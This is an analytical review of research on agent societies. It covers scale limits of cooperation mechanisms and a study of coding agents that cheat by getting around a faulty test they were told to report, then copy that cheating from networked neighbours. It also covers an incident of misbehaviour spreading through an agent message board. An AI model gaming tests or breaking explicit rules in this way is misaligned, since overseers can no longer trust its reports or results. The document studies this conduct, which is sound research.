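Some forms of cooperation depend on correlations that random meetings remove. *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) reports rule-based simulations in which agents who return favours sustained cooperation in a population of 20 but not in one of 40, because the same two agents no longer met often enough. Keeping partners fixed restored cooperation. For such a mechanism, a small simulation can be more misleading than a mean-field model.

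Wu and Xiao try to predict the population size at which a mechanism fails before anyone runs the large simulation. For each channel of social information, they multiply the share of decisions the information reaches by how much it changes behaviour when it does, then add up the results. For gossip, suppose each report reaches f agents, who remember it for τ rounds. In a population of N, the chance that an agent has heard about its current partner depends on fτ/N, so gossip should fail at a size proportional to fτ.

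In simulations with unlimited memory, the size at which gossip failed grew as fτ with an exponent of 1.00, as predicted. An earlier test, in which agents could remember only 20 reports, gave an exponent of 0.245 and failed the criterion Wu and Xiao had set. They suggest that new reports pushed out old ones before τ rounds had passed. In a separate check against a published model with limited memory, their predicted critical size was too low by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

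In a later experiment, language-model agents decided whether to give to a partner, and one scripted agent refused. Among eight agents, gossip about refusals led to ten punishments, including some against agents who had punished others. Among 64 agents, the gossip reached none of the 945 decisions, and no one was punished. A modeller who extrapolated from the group of eight would wrongly expect punishment to help sustain cooperation in the larger group.

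### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether coding agents copy each other's rule-breaking. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions told them to report a faulty test and forbade getting around it. Breaking this rule counted as cheating.

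One experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent per network always cheated, and 64 planted agents never did. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The number of agents with a cheating neighbour depends on where the cheating agents are in the network, as well as on the overall rate of cheating. Suppose that 19 of the 256 agents (7.4%) cheat, and that the network is a regular lattice in which neighbours are often linked to each other, as in half of Vaid's design. The table applies the rates of 44% and 2% to three arrangements of these 19 agents.

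| Arrangement of the 19 cheaters | Agents with a cheating neighbour | Expected cheating in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| One compact cluster | 37 (14%) | 8% |
| Independent of each other | 95 (37%) | 18% |
| Spread out, with no shared neighbours | 114 (45%) | 21% |

A mean-field model uses only the 7.4% as input, so it has to assume the middle row. If the cheaters form a cluster, it predicts more than twice the correct amount of cheating. It also cannot predict where the next cheaters will be, because it gives every agent the same risk, when the actual risks are 44% for some agents and 2% for others. Knowing how often two neighbours both cheat would help, but would still not determine how many agents have at least one cheater among their six neighbours.

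The two rates are averages and do not measure influence alone. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of the agents, or about 21 per network, cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. At most six of them could have seen that cheat, so most of this cheating had another source. Vaid found one possible source in a separate experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none who saw an empty record. The faulty test is thus a shared cause that can produce cheating in many places at once.

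The rate of cheating also depends on the problem the agents are working on. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds without warnings, while warnings held it to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. An average over both problems doesn't accurately describe either one, and it exaggerates the difference between exposed and unexposed agents if many unexposed agents worked on the second problem.

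Vaid's experiments controlling what the agents saw provide better evidence of influence. Adding one accepted cheat to the shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too.

Exposure also changed what agents did later. Agents were given a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, and 70% of those who had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A model that tracks only current actions would miss most of this effect, because the difference comes from what remains in an agent's conversation.

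### From simulated groups to deployed systems

Simulating groups of several sizes can show whether an outcome depends on size. But the thresholds in the naming game vary so widely that a result that is stable at 50 agents may not hold at 5,000.

The behaviour of individual agents can also change after the test. Wu and Xiao found that the share of agents who gave to a partner they knew nothing about rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name stayed the same. The direction of most effects was more stable than their size. Knowing the direction may be enough to predict that gossip reduces giving, but predicting which convention wins can require exact probabilities. In the naming game with a memory of one interaction, changing p from 0.55 to 0.45 changes which convention wins in a large population.

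Deployed agents also differ from simulated ones in how they meet. Passaro and colleagues cite studies of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where hundreds of thousands of agents form strongly hierarchical communities. Well-mixed tests do not cover the hubs in these communities. Most naming-game results also come from identical copies of older models choosing between two words. Identical copies make correlated errors, which a mixed population may share only in part.

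Finally, agents outside the laboratory can choose what they read. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which misbehaviour seems to have spread through a message board shared by a swarm of agents. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been more inclined to misbehave from the start. A correlation between reading the board and cheating could therefore come from influence, selection or both. Separating the two would require recording what each agent read and when, and comparing the readers with similar agents that were also looking for ways to cheat but never saw the board.
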